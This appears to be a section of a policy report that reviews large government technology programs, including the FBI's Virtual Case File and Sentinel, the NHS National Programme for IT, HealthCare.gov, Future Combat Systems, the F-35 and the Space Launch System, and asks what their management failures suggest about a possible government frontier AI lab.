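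The evidence for extending a working system in small steps is stronger than the evidence for having government employees write all the code. IBM built Harvest and Lockheed Martin upgraded the old GPS ground system, so contractors can do this kind of work for a government that knows what it needs. But an agency still needs its own experts to choose the steps and to recognize when a contractor is agreeing to something impossible. Turbulence had a difficult start even though its parts were smaller, so breaking up a program is not enough if the same weak managers run the pieces.

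The NSA never ran the most informative experiment, which was to give ThinThread more staff and proper documentation and extend it one site at a time. Benington thought SAGE's managers should have done much the same with their prototype in the 1950s. If Hayden's engineers were right that ThinThread would not scale, the agency could have found out for a small fraction of what it spent on Trailblazer.

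## The FBI Virtual Case File and the NHS National Programme for IT, 2000 to 2014

SAIC, the main contractor on Trailblazer, also tried to build the Virtual Case File (VCF), an electronic filing system for FBI agents, which the FBI canceled in 2005. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) was then trying to build a similar system for patients on a much larger scale, and in 2013 the US government's health insurance website broke down on its first day. None of these programs needed new science. They were also public, so auditors could describe in detail what went wrong.

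### What FBI agents needed

In 2000 the FBI's official case records were still on paper. Agents also had a computer system, Automated Case Support (ACS), launched in 1995, but it had no mouse or icons and took 12 screens to upload one document, so some agents avoided it. More than 13,000 of the bureau's desktop computers were too old to run modern software, and agents could not reliably email each other about their cases, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization* (2005). Lerner (2026) writes in *How the FBI blew $1 billion on an efficiency project* that after the September 11 attacks, the bureau's Florida staff relied on an overnight courier to get their files on the suspects to Washington.

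Congress had approved $379.8 million in November 2000 for a three-year modernization program called Trilogy. One contractor, DynCorp, would supply computers and networks. Another, SAIC, would improve the main investigative applications, mostly by giving ACS a web interface. After the attacks, the FBI decided that ACS would still be obsolete with a better interface, and asked SAIC to build a new system. Agents would enter information once, and colleagues in any office could search it.

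### How the requirements grew

FBI staff and contractors spent the first half of 2002 working out what VCF should do, and produced a requirements document of more than 800 pages. In the year to December 2003 the FBI asked for over 400 changes to it. One project manager told the inspector general that the scope of Trilogy as a whole had grown by about 80%.

The FBI was also trying to finish Trilogy sooner, and Congress provided an extra $78 million to speed it up. But DynCorp's successor completed the computers and network in April 2004, one month before the original deadline and nearly two years after the accelerated one. Trilogy's total funding reached $581.1 million.

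FBI managers blamed much of the trouble on the contracts, which were cost-plus and had no firm milestones or penalties for missing dates. Contractors advising the bureau thought weak government management mattered more, and a good deal of evidence supports their view. From November 2001, Trilogy went through 15 key managers, including five permanent or acting chief information officers. The Justice Department had also made the FBI coordinate the two contractors' work itself, although nobody at the bureau had experience doing so.

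### The plan to switch over all at once

The FBI planned a "flash cutover", in which about 28,000 employees at some 600 sites would start using VCF and lose access to ACS at almost the same time. *A Review of the FBI's Trilogy Information Technology Modernization Program* (2004), by a National Research Council committee of outside experts, described the plan as "nearly guaranteed to cause mission-critical failures".

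Suppose a fault costs every user an hour a day and takes ten working days to fix. If the FBI first launches the system in one office of 200 people, it loses 2,000 hours. If it launches everywhere at once, to 28,000 users, it loses 280,000 hours, and agents can't go back to the old system while they wait.

A flash cutover is less risky if the software has been tested thoroughly, but the FBI had set aside less than 10% of the schedule for testing, and SAIC was cutting even that. The committee's rule of thumb was 35 to 50%. The committee, which had seen only a mock-up of VCF, also pointed out that saying a system "works" can mean anything from computers finding each other on a network to real users handling a full load of real files.

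The National Research Council put some of the blame outside the FBI. The bureau needed Congress's permission to move more than $500,000 between budget lines. It also reported that its computing had been the subject of more than 100 investigations and audits, which took up the time of its few qualified managers.

### What SAIC delivered

SAIC delivered the first version on schedule in December 2003. It contained 700,000 lines of code, according to IEEE Spectrum (2005). The FBI rejected it for several faults, including search features that did not work. SAIC fixed an initial list of 17 problems by March, but a group of outside engineers had meanwhile identified 37 basic flaws in the design. For example, one server sat directly above its backup, so a single spill could have disabled both. The engineers thought the FBI should have had enough expertise to be an educated customer and direct more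 of the technical work.

The FBI agreed to pay another $16.4 million for a reduced version, which agents in New Orleans and Baton Rouge tested in early 2005. They could approve documents electronically, but the documents then went into ACS and onto paper as before. Nextgov's *Audit faults VCF management* (2005) quoted an FBI official as saying that SAIC had completed only a tenth of the planned capability. The FBI terminated VCF that March, after spending about $170 million, including $105 million on unusable code.

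The new computers and network worked, but Congress had not heard how badly the software was going. At a hearing published as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Information Technology Modernization Program, Trilogy* (2005), Senator Patrick Leahy complained that the FBI's director had told senators in May 2004 that parts of VCF were on track for that year.

The two reviews gave conflicting advice. The inspector general wanted the FBI to freeze the critical requirements before it signed another contract. The National Research Council's committee thought that even experienced developers could not specify everything in advance, and recommended building small prototypes and improving them with real users. The FBI tried something close to each approach in turn on its next project, Sentinel.

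### Sentinel, first by contract and then in-house

In March 2006 the FBI gave Lockheed Martin a $305 million contract to build Sentinel in four phases. The whole project was to cost $425 million and finish in December 2009. Managers imposed much stricter controls than they had on VCF, and Lerner reports that the first phase alone produced more than 20,000 pages of documentation. That phase gave ACS a web interface, similar to the one SAIC had originally been hired to build, and agents began using it in 2007.

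For the second phase, Lockheed delivered three of eight expected electronic forms in December 2009, and the agents who tested them strongly disliked them. The software had no autosave and could delete hours of work. Lockheed eventually fixed the worst problems, but in July 2010 the FBI ordered it to stop work on the remaining phases. The FBI had by then spent about $405 million on the project. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization that advises the government, estimated that finishing would take another six years and $351 million.

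Meanwhile, a few FBI employees with technical skills had built their own prototype, called Lavender. After they demonstrated it to executives, the bureau turned down Lockheed's offer to finish Sentinel in three years for $194 million and took over the work. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Status of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Implementation of the Sentinel Project* (2011) records that Lockheed's Sentinel staff fell from about 135 to 10. The new team had around 40 people, fewer than half of them programmers, and a budget of $32.6 million.

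The Sentinel team developed the software iteratively in two-week "sprints" and scored each task in points according to its size. By late August 2011 it had finished 1,545 of 3,093 points and was averaging 80 per sprint. At that rate, the rest would take about 19 more sprints, or nine months. The FBI was then aiming to finish development within weeks. The inspector general used the points to project completion in June 2012, and Sentinel went live on July 1, 2012.

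Auditors found that by August 2011 the Sentinel team had not released any of its new functions to all users, although Lerner writes that it regularly released working software to users across the agency. The team had planned four quarterly releases but cut the number to two, then one. When 743 employees tried the system in October 2011, it went down twice because the hardware was too weak. The auditors also could not confirm that completed tasks had met the team's own standards. Sentinel is therefore better evidence for a small expert team and frequent demonstrations than for frequent releases.

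The whole case-management system cost more than $32.6 million, because the team inherited five years of work on requirements and data. By 2014 Sentinel's total budget had risen to $551.4 million, though the increase paid for two years of operation and some new functions. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Status of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Sentinel Program* (2014) surveyed employees and found that most thought Sentinel had helped the FBI. But only 42% of those who used its search function said they often got the results they needed. Most special agents reported that Sentinel had made them less productive, because they now had to index their own documents.

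Lockheed's period in charge is also a warning about oversight. Lerner (2026), in *Sentinel, or the case of the high price of technical delivery risk*, counts at least 18 government bodies that supervised the two FBI projects. They mostly asked for better plans and more documents. In 2009 the inspector general recommended more user involvement and a government engineer on the project, but Lerner credits FBI staff and new leaders from outside government with the change of course.

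### The NHS National Programme for IT

The NHS program began in 2002 and was meant to give every patient in England an electronic record that any hospital or family doctor could use. In 2006 the National Audit Office estimated that the program would cost £12.4 billion over ten years.

Hospitals had bought their own computers, and many systems could not exchange information. The health department decided to buy centrally instead. It divided England into five regions and, in 2003 and 2004, chose one supplier of detailed care records for each. BT won the contract for London, Fujitsu the south, CSC the northwest and West Midlands, and Accenture the other two regions. BT also won contracts for a national network and for the "Spine", a central system that holds patients' basic details and passes messages between local systems.

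Officials negotiated these contracts quickly and on tough terms, and generally paid suppliers only once a system was working. This avoided the main weakness of the FBI's cost-plus contracts, but suppliers had agreed to deliver software that was unfinished or designed for American hospitals, and they lost money when it ran late. Accenture set aside about $450 million for losses and left in 2006, handing its regions to CSC. Fujitsu's contract ended in 2008 after it and the department failed to agree on new terms, and they spent years in a legal dispute. The department then depended heavily on BT and CSC, so it had little leverage over either.

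Hospitals had not chosen the systems and often did not want them. Many would have to give up software that their staff liked, and doctors complained that nobody had consulted them about how they worked. The government was also turning many hospitals into foundation trusts, which were largely independent and hard to force into adopting the systems. Some early installations went badly enough to frighten other hospitals. The Royal Free Hospital in London, for example, had to hire extra staff and lost income after its new system went live in 2008.

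By March 2011 the program had spent £6.4 billion, including £2.7 billion on detailed care records. The National Audit Office concluded that the £2.7 billion had not been value for money, and had no confidence that a further £4.3 billion would be. That September the government announced that it would dismantle the program and let hospitals choose their own systems.

The government kept paying for the programme after dismantling it, because the contracts continued. In 2013 the National Audit Office reported a forecast cost of £9.8 billion for all the programme's parts. Benefits up to March 2012 were estimated at £3.7 billion, about half of what the department had spent by then. The Public Accounts Committee noted that the £9.8 billion excluded the final cost of the Fujitsu dispute. It also found that only 22 hospital trusts were taking CSC's main system, compared with the 220 originally planned,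 while the system's estimated cost had fallen only from £3.1 billion to £2.2 billion.

Other parts of the program succeeded:

| Part | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed care records | Replace hospitals' own clinical systems | Late, incomplete and abandoned as a national system |
| N3 | Connect NHS sites | Completed and widely used |
| Digital imaging | Replace X-ray film | In every acute hospital trust by the end of 2007 |
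| Spine | Identify patients and pass messages | Worked, then rebuilt in 2014 |

The successful parts of the NHS programme had narrower jobs that were much the same everywhere. An X-ray department could stop using film without changing how the rest of the hospital worked, and many radiologists already wanted to. But a care record affects almost every ward and clinic, and each hospital does things a little differently. This suggests that central purchasing was a reasonable way to buy shared infrastructure but worked poorly for systems that required hospital staff to change how they worked.

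The NHS's own information center rebuilt the Spine with help from a small software company, using mostly free software, and moved the core services to the new system over one holiday weekend in August 2014. This shows that a sudden switch can work, but the new Spine did the same job as the old one and kept its connections to local systems, so hospitals did not have to learn anything new. VCF would have changed how every FBI agent worked.

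### HealthCare.gov as a test

HealthCare.gov opened on October 1, 2013, to sell health insurance in 36 states. Six people enrolled on the first day. The agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, had repeated several of the FBI's mistakes. It coordinated dozens of contracts itself without the necessary expertise, kept changing the requirements, and left little time to test the complete system. GAO later found that the main contract, with CGI Federal, had grown from $56 million to more than $200 million.

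The White House appointed Jeffrey Zients, a businessman and former budget official, to lead the repairs. A small group of engineers, several from Silicon Valley companies, worked alongside the contractors' staff. They installed tools to show where the site was failing and held daily meetings where anyone who knew the answer was expected to speak, regardless of rank or employer. By December 1, the average response time had fallen from about eight seconds to less than one, and the error rate from about 6% to below 1%. By the following spring, about 5.4 million people had chosen plans through the site.

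The new engineers arrived with the president's backing, so they could settle disputes that had gone on for months. The same people might have achieved little as junior advisers a year earlier. Talent and authority changed at the same time, so we can't separate their effects or conclude that the government had simply lacked talent.

The government did not need new purchasing rules to fix HealthCare.gov. Most of the original contractors stayed through the repair, and CGI was replaced only in January 2014, after the site was working. The old rules may still have helped cause the failure by favoring companies that were good at winning federal contracts. The rescue also had far more political attention than an ordinary software project will get.

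### Digital services after the rescues

Both governments tried to make this kind of expertise permanent. Britain created the Government Digital Service in 2011, before the HealthCare.gov failure. It replaced hundreds of government websites with one, GOV.UK, and could block wasteful technology spending by other departments. In March 2014 the United States launched 18F, a team of designers and programmers that other agencies could hire. The US Digital Service followed in August under Mikey Dickerson, one of the engineers who had repaired HealthCare.gov.

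These units had failures too. The Government Digital Service built an identity-checking system called Verify and expected 25 million people to use it by 2020. Fewer than four million had signed up by early 2019, and several large departments preferred their own systems. The government closed it in 2023. Verify's developers were technically capable but could not make other departments adopt it, a problem the NHS program also had.

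The British and American units have since gone in different directions. In January 2025 Britain merged other digital and AI teams with the Government Digital Service, which kept its name. In the same month President Trump renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service, after the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting initiative then led by Elon Musk. Dozens of its original staff resigned or were dismissed within weeks, and on March 1 the government closed 18F. In less than two months, the new administration had dispersed teams that took ten years to build. Officials still wanted technologists in government, however, and in December 2025 the administration announced the US Tech Force, a scheme to recruit about 1,000 of them for temporary jobs.

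### Does administrative software say anything about frontier research?

A supporter of a government AI lab could reasonably object that, unlike these programs, the lab would not have to replace old software in hundreds of offices or persuade thousands of reluctant doctors to change their habits, because its users would mostly be its own researchers. Ambitious scientists who would never apply to work on FBI case-management software might join a national AI project, and the government would presumably give the lab more attention than it gave the Virtual Case File.

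The objection is right about the NHS care records, which failed largely because of their users. Their failure is weak evidence about whether a state could train a frontier model. Failing at something easy also doesn't mean a government will fail at something hard. NASA landed people on the moon with software that was much more difficult for its time than VCF was.

A government frontier AI lab would have to do many of the same things as these programs. It would buy data centers, coordinate contractors, test complicated systems and report problems to people who do not want to hear about them. The FBI struggled with the Virtual Case File because it could not tell whether its contractor's design and schedule were sound. Such judgments are harder in frontier AI, where there are fewer experts and less agreement about good practice. Hiring would also be harder. In 2004, the National Research Council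 thought the FBI's top salary of $174,500 was enough to attract highly qualified technology managers, but leading AI companies now pay their best researchers many times that amount.

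## Future Combat Systems and the F-35, 2003 to 2026

In 2003 the US Army hired Boeing to run Future Combat Systems (FCS), a plan to replace most of the Army's combat vehicles with lighter ones linked by a computer network. Boeing's main subcontractor was SAIC, the company that struggled with the much smaller Trailblazer and Virtual Case File programs. The Pentagon canceled FCS in 2009, after the Army had spent around $18 billion. The F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin has been developing since 2001, has also run far over budget and many years late. But the Pentagon did not cancel it, and in October 2026 agreed in principle to buy at least 850 more.

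### Replacing armor with information

During the 1999 war over Kosovo, the Army took weeks to move a force of helicopters and armored vehicles into Albania, and its leaders decided its equipment was too heavy. An Abrams tank weighs nearly 70 tons. The Army wanted FCS vehicles to weigh 19 tons, light enough to travel in a C-130, its most common transport plane.

A 19-ton vehicle can't carry enough armor to survive a hit from a tank, so FCS crews would have to find the enemy and shoot first. Drones, robots, ground sensors and crewed vehicles would share whatever they detected, so every commander in a brigade would have the same picture almost immediately. The crews' safety therefore depended on the network. In March 2008 GAO reported that the Army expected software to control about 95% of FCS's functions, and that over three-quarters of the code was for the network.

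FCS radios would have to relay each other's messages over limited bandwidth while their vehicles moved, whereas a mobile phone communicates with a fixed tower. Ten radios can form 45 pairs and 100 radios can form 4,950, so a network that works in a small demonstration may fail in a full brigade.

### Why the Army hired Boeing

The Army considered FCS its hardest technical job yet and decided that its own workforce could not manage it. It therefore made Boeing the lead systems integrator, a contractor that defines, manages and integrates a whole program, work the government would otherwise do. An ordinary prime contractor builds what the program office asks for, but Boeing also helped the Army decide what to ask for, ran the competitions for subcontracts, and developed two critical pieces of software itself.

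The Army hoped that working this closely with Boeing would lead to faster decisions and less rework. It also wanted a contractor that would concentrate on development instead of future profits from production. A 2006 contract barred Boeing and SAIC from competing for any more FCS subcontracts. But in 2007 the Army chose Boeing as prime contractor for the first production, which largely undid the effort to keep the contractor focused on development.

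In testimony to a Senate subcommittee in June 2009, GAO warned that an agency that shares decisions with a contractor acquires a stake in them and finds it harder to criticize the results. This is especially risky when the contractor has more expertise than the agency, and the Army had hired Boeing because Boeing knew more. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the Pentagon, urged the Army to keep a competent team of its own to measure progress.

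The Future Combat Systems (FCS) contract gave the Army little leverage over Boeing. It was cost-plus, and Boeing might earn its full fee of $2.3 billion as long as it did its best, even if FCS did not work. Boeing could collect over 80% of that fee, more than $1.8 billion, by the final design review in 2011, before the tests that would show whether the prototypes worked together.

The Coast Guard had a similar experience with Deepwater, a program to replace its ships and aircraft. In 2002 it hired a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman as lead systems integrator. The venture lengthened eight old patrol boats, their hulls buckled, and the Coast Guard retired all eight. It took over the integrator's job in 2007. The following year Congress barred the Pentagon from hiring new lead systems integrators after 2010.

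### How Future Combat Systems failed

FCS entered development in 2003 with only 40% of its critical technologies near maturity, although Pentagon policy required all of them to be mature. The Office of the Secretary of Defense approved the start anyway. It later decided to hold a follow-up review but never did. The Army thought it could finish the remaining technologies in three years, and it allowed about five and a half years to settle thousands of requirements and develop the network and every vehicle. By comparison, GAO calculates that major weapon programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability.

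FCS needed nearly all of its technologies to work, whereas General Groves had improved the Manhattan Project's odds by pursuing several routes when only one had to work. If a system depends on ten technologies and each independently has a 90% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all ten will be ready is 35%. FCS also relied on new radios from separate Army and Pentagon programs that were running late.

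The software estimate for Future Combat Systems grew from 33 million lines of code in 2003 to 95 million in 2008 and more than 114 million in 2009. The 2008 figure was about four times the size of the F-35's software. GAO examined five of the main software packages and found that the developers had received late, vague or incomplete requirements. Four of the five teams had to redo work or postpone functions, and their delays held up other teams.

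The Army tried to develop the software iteratively, planning a series of builds and following several practices common at leading software companies. But it scheduled the first major test of the network with soldiers for 2012, nine years after development began. Users could not correct the design early because they had so little to try.

The vehicles meanwhile grew from 19 tons to 29, too heavy for the C-130, the plane that had set their size, and the Army gave up on using it as their main transport. The Army had relied on the network instead of armor to keep the vehicles light. The heavier vehicles still depended on that network, which nobody had shown would work.

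By the preliminary design review in May 2009, the Army had used about 60% of its development money and schedule. The remaining 40% had to cover detailed design, prototypes and testing, usually the hardest and most expensive part. The Army also planned to ask Congress for the first production money in February 2011, before demonstrating the network.

Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced in April 2009 that he would cancel the vehicles. He objected to the fee structure and to designs that ignored what the military had learned in Iraq and Afghanistan. Insurgents there were killing soldiers with buried bombs that a network of sensors often could not detect, and the Pentagon had responded by buying thousands of heavy trucks built to survive explosions. The Army's requirements for the vehicles had become outdated before it could build any that met them.

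GAO concluded that these difficulties were apparent from the start. The lead systems integrator probably made them more expensive and harder to see, but the technology would still have been immature under an ordinary contract.

### What the auditors wanted to keep

GAO thought several parts of FCS were worth copying. The Army had planned its equipment as one connected force, instead of buying each vehicle separately and linking them afterwards, as it usually had. The Army could also veto Boeing's choice of subcontractors, so it knew more than usual about the companies further down the supply chain and could insist on common parts.

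GAO also praised a task force of soldiers that the Army had set up in 2006 to try out the equipment closest to completion. The soldiers found faults and suggested design changes, but the Army still dropped its new missile launcher in 2010, after the missiles missed several targets, and canceled most of the other early items in 2011. It learned of the problems relatively cheaply, though, by giving a few pieces of equipment to a small number of users.

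Replacing the vehicles has proved difficult even without the network. The Army canceled their successor, the Ground Combat Vehicle, in 2014 and is now developing another, the XM30. The Army still uses the Bradley, which entered service in the 1980s.

### Building the F-35 while developing it

The F-35 comes in three versions: the F-35A for the Air Force, the F-35B for the Marine Corps, which can land vertically, and the F-35C for aircraft carriers. A government program office manages the F-35, with Lockheed as prime contractor for the aircraft and Pratt & Whitney for the engine. Production began in 2006, the year of the first flight, but the original development program was not complete until March 2024, more than a decade late. By then Lockheed had delivered roughly 1,000 aircraft.

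Engineers call this overlap "concurrency." Suppose a factory builds 100 jets a year and testers discover after three years that a part cracks too early. If replacing the part costs $1 million per jet, the government must spend $300 million to fix a flaw that would have cost very little to correct at the design stage. But the military has had 300 jets to train with, and the factory has kept its skilled workers. Overlap makes most sense when time is very valuable and few copies need fixing. Groves took a similar risk when DuPont built Hanford before the science was settled, but he was building only a few plants, and in wartime.

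The decision to start producing the F-35 before its development was finished still causes problems. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) counts 830 ways in which aircraft have not met the contract's specifications, of which 475 remained unresolved in March 2025, some after 15 years. Examples include parts that crack, corrode or come loose too soon. Program officials attributed the problems largely to this overlap, known as concurrency, and said that most carried little risk, but they could not give GAO the data to support this. The details were scattered across hundreds of documents.

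In 2001 the Pentagon expected to spend $233 billion on developing and buying the F-35. By December 2023 the estimate had risen 108%, to $485 billion, for several hundred fewer aircraft, though it was only 23% above the revised baseline of 2012. GAO blames most of the earlier growth on starting with too little knowledge and on building aircraft before development was finished. Operation and maintenance bring the total above $2 trillion over the life of the aircraft. The program office attributes about half of that total to inflation, according to TWZ's *Air Force Now Denies Receiving F-35s Without Radars*.

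### The maintenance software

Lockheed also developed the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), which helps crews plan missions, order parts and decide whether a jet is safe to fly. Errors in ALIS records can ground a jet that is safe to fly.

ALIS records were often wrong. Parts arrived with missing or corrupt electronic histories, and crews had to correct them by hand or keep separate records. In 2020 GAO reported that one Air Force unit spent more than 45,000 hours a year on extra tasks and workarounds, about the work of 22 full-time employees. Around 2019 the Air Force's own programmers began writing replacement applications with maintenance crews in Nevada. But the government had not secured clear rights to much of the software and data it needed, so it could not simply take over the system as the FBI had taken over Sentinel.

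In January 2020 the Pentagon announced a successor to ALIS, the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN), due by the end of 2022. The program deployed smaller, lighter servers, but at the deadline bases were still running ALIS software on them. The program is now replacing ALIS piece by piece, which is slower than the Pentagon promised but safer than switching every squadron to untested software.

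The Pentagon still has trouble tracking F-35 spare parts. A November 2026 GAO report found that the government's official records left out over 17,000 parts, together worth $1.3 billion or more (D'Urso, 2026, *Pentagon Still Cannot Account for Billions of Dollars in F-35 Spare Parts*). Software is partly responsible, but the government and its contractors have also failed to reconcile their inventories. More than a million other parts have disappeared, but those are worth $85 million in total (Losey, 2026, *New Report*).

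### Technology Refresh 3 and Block 4

The F-35's largest current software problems come from two linked upgrades. Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) provides a faster processor, more memory, new sensors and the software to run them. Block 4 uses that computing power for new weapons, better radar and defenses against newer threats, so most of it has to wait for TR-3.

The TR-3 processor went into production with an immature design, and suppliers delivered too few units, late and with defects. Test pilots found the software unstable, with unreliable startup and faults in the radar and cockpit displays. The factory kept building jets with the new hardware, but the US military refused to accept them without working software, so Lockheed parked them.

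In July 2024 the program office changed its mind and began accepting jets that could be used only for training, partly because it thought leaving more than 100 expensive aircraft parked at Lockheed's sites was too risky. By May 2025 it had accepted 174 of them. It withheld about $5 million per jet, roughly 5% of the purchase price, until Lockheed met certain conditions.

All 110 F-35s that Lockheed delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days in 2023. Some of the delay came from the months when finished jets waited for software, but the factory was also short of parts. Pratt & Whitney also delivered all 123 of its engines late.

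GAO found that the contractors had nevertheless earned hundreds of millions of dollars in performance fees. Under one contract, Lockheed could earn part of its on-time delivery fee for a jet delivered up to 60 days late. When officials realized Lockheed would miss most of the on-time fees for later jets, they redirected more than $200 million of those fees to software laboratories, repairs and test equipment. This may have helped address the causes of the delays, but it also gave Lockheed a second chance to earn the money.

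Block 4 is at least five years behind schedule and, according to GAO, more than $6 billion over its original estimate. The Pentagon has not published a new estimate since 2021, when it expected to spend $16.5 billion, up from $10.6 billion. In 2018 it promised 66 new capabilities by 2026. It now plans to deliver fewer by 2031 at the earliest and leave others for later programs not yet defined.

Some of the postponed features need a better engine. More powerful electronics produce more heat, and the current engine has to work harder to cool them, which wears it out sooner. The program expects this extra wear to cost $38 billion over the fleet's lifetime. Upgrading the computers therefore means upgrading the engine too, and interactions like this make a program complex.

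Some of the newest jets lack radars as well as software. In June 2026 the military confirmed that it had accepted at least six F-35Bs without radars, TWZ's *It's Official* reported, because the first production batch of the new Block 4 radar is not due until 2028. The factory had already switched to an airframe designed for the new radar, and the old one reportedly does not fit. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military Prepares to Accept F-35s Without Radars* notes that these aircraft can fly and do some training but are of limited use in combat. A program spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that officials had chosen "a highly concurrent development and production program" while fully understanding the risk. Twenty years after production began, the program was again overlapping development with production, which had caused many of its earlier problems.

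Older jets are also waiting for conversion. A Navy depot finished its first F-35B upgrades to TR-3 hardware in June 2026, according to *FRCE Delivers First F-35Bs with Technology Refresh-3 Upgrades* (Satam, 2026). That month, *Snapshot* (Thomas, 2026) reported that fewer than 30% of Britain's F-35Bs had the configuration needed for Block 4.

### How many of the jets are ready

A jet is mission capable if it can fly and perform at least one of its assigned missions, and fully mission capable if it can perform all of them. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) gives both rates for the American fleet:

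| Fiscal year | Mission capable | Fully mission capable |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 67% | 38% |
| 2025 | 44% | 25% |
| Goal for 2030 | 80% | 65% |

Air Force officials blamed the latest fall partly on accepting new jets without working software, and also on scarce parts and corrosion. A rough calculation suggests that software was not the main problem. The United States had about 800 F-35s in 2025, so a rate of 25% means about 200 were fully capable. Even if all 174 training-only aircraft were American, excluding them would raise the rate only to about 32%, still below the 2021 rate.

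The F-35 program office concluded that the military had spent too much on new aircraft and too little on the parts and repair shops to support them. The office wants an extra $13.7 billion through 2031 to reach its goals. More than $7 billion of that would go to parts and repair materials, some of which suppliers already struggle to make.

### The case for the F-35

Despite these problems, the F-35 program had delivered more than 1,100 aircraft by September 2025. The F-35A costs about as much to buy as the newest version of the F-15, a 1970s design that is far easier to detect on radar.

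Israel announced in 2018 that it had used the F-35 in combat, and the US Marines used it in Afghanistan later that year. In June 2025 Israeli F-35s attacked Iran, and that September Dutch F-35s helped shoot down Russian drones over Poland. None of these operations tested the aircraft against an air force as strong as China's, but they are better evidence than SAGE's exercises. Failed upgrades did not stop earlier aircraft from being useful. The jets over Iran almost certainly had the older computers, because the TR-3 version was not yet ready for combat.

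Foreign governments continue to buy the F-35. *U.S. Approves F-35 Foreign Military Sale to Saudi Arabia* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the State Department approved a possible sale of 48 F-35As for an estimated $24.3 billion. *Canada Receives Its First Two CF-35A Fighters at Luke Air Force Base* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that Canada received its first two jets in October. These customers had alternatives, and Spain decided in 2025 to stay with European aircraft. But exports are an imperfect test of quality, since countries also buy American weapons to strengthen their alliance with the United States, and few other stealth fighters are for sale.

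The ten-year F-35 agreement announced on October 22, 2026, sets a minimum of 850 aircraft for the US military. In return, Lockheed will spend at least $7 billion of its own money to support the program, according to the Pentagon announcement reprinted in Seapower Magazine's *Department of War and Lockheed Martin Finalize Landmark 10-Year F-35 Deal* (2026). The agreement is not yet a contract and still needs approval and money from Congress (Satam, *Pentagon, Lockheed Martin Reach 10-Year Framework Agreement for 850 F-35s*, 2026).

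The plan assumes that Lockheed will build 156 jets a year, including those for export. A year earlier, program officials had told GAO that this was the most the factory could build and that Lockheed was not meeting demand for 153. GAO had recommended checking how many jets the company could deliver on time before deciding how many to buy.

### Why the Pentagon canceled only one

In the April 2009 announcement that canceled the FCS vehicles, Gates also proposed buying 30 F-35s in the next budget year, up from 14, and ending production of the F-22, the only other American stealth fighter. The F-35 was already over budget and behind schedule, and over the next year its costs rose enough to trigger the Nunn-McCurdy law, the same law that later led to a review of OCX.

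| | Future Combat Systems | F-35 |
|---|---|---|
| State in April 2009 | Preliminary designs | Test aircraft flying, early production under way |
| Alternative | Upgraded tanks and Bradleys, bomb-resistant trucks | Older fighters without stealth |
| Foreign partners | None sharing the cost | Eight |
| Usable in part? | Vehicles depended on the network | Each jet can fly with older software |

The Army had vehicles it could keep upgrading, and the Pentagon was already buying trucks better suited to the wars it was fighting. After Gates ended F-22 production, the Air Force had no other stealth fighter to buy, and the Marines had no other replacement for their aging Harrier jump jets. Canceling the F-35 would also have upset eight allies that had helped pay for it.

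The F-35 could be useful before it was finished, which probably explains the programs' different outcomes better than politics does, since both had many suppliers and defenders in Congress. A pilot can fly a single jet with incomplete software, but a lightly armored FCS vehicle without its network would have been more vulnerable than the vehicle it replaced. OCX, like FCS, had limited use until it was finished.

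Building the F-35 while still developing it made its mistakes more expensive, but it also made the program much harder to cancel. In 2009 the Army had not yet asked Congress to pay for production of the main FCS vehicles, so Gates could cancel them without scrapping a fleet or closing a factory. By the time auditors understood the F-35's problems, the military already owned F-35s that needed parts, repairs and upgrades from the same contractors, and it was retiring the older jets they replaced.

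## Commercial Crew, the Space Launch System and Operation Warp Speed, 2006 to 2026

While the Pentagon committed to one supplier for the F-35, NASA bought rockets and spacecraft in two ways. For the Space Launch System (SLS), its new moon rocket, NASA mostly repays its contractors' costs and owns what they build. For flights to the International Space Station, it pays companies a fixed price and they keep the vehicles. The same agency used both methods in the same years, so comparing them is cleaner than comparing, say, GPS in the 1970s with OCX.

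### How Congress shaped the Space Launch System

In 2010 President Obama proposed canceling Constellation, a late and underfunded NASA program to return astronauts to the moon. The space shuttle was about to retire too, so factories in several states stood to lose most of their work. Congress responded with the NASA Authorization Act of 2010. GAO's *NASA* (2026), an annual review of the agency's largest projects, lists that act as the source of the requirement for the Space Launch System (SLS).

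The act told NASA to build a rocket that could lift 70 to 100 tons into low orbit, and eventually 130 tons, with a target of the end of 2016. It also told NASA to use existing contracts, workers and hardware from the shuttle and Constellation wherever practical. This requirement largely determined how NASA would build the rocket and who would get the work.

NASA chose a design for the Space Launch System with four shuttle engines and longer versions of the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters. It gave most of the work, mainly on cost-plus terms, to companies that already held shuttle or Constellation contracts.

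Reusing shuttle parts was supposed to save money, but SLS drops all four of its engines in the ocean on each flight, while the shuttle's engines were recovered every time. New ones cost about $100 million each. SpaceRef reports that NASA had expected the engines and boosters to cost about $7 billion over 14 years. In 2023 the agency's inspector general projected at least $13.1 billion over nearly 25 years. According to Payload's *NASA Inspector General Highly Critical of SLS Spending*, the inspector general blamed both the inherited design and the cost-plus contracts.

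### What SLS has cost and done

SLS first flew in November 2022, on Artemis I, which sent an uncrewed Orion capsule around the moon. The flight came nearly four years later than NASA had planned and six years after Congress's target. NASA's Office of Inspector General (2023) projected that the SLS program would cost $23.8 billion through 2025.

The inspector general also estimated that each of the first four launches would cost $4.1 billion, excluding development. CBS News broke this down into about $2.2 billion for the rocket, $1.3 billion for Orion and its European-built service module, and $568 million for ground systems. NASA hoped to halve the rocket's price by moving to a single services contract, but the inspector general considered that goal highly unrealistic.

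In April 2026 Artemis II took four astronauts around the moon and back, the first people to travel beyond low Earth orbit since 1972. The rocket that launched them, SLS, has succeeded on both its flights, but NASA needed almost three and a half years between them.

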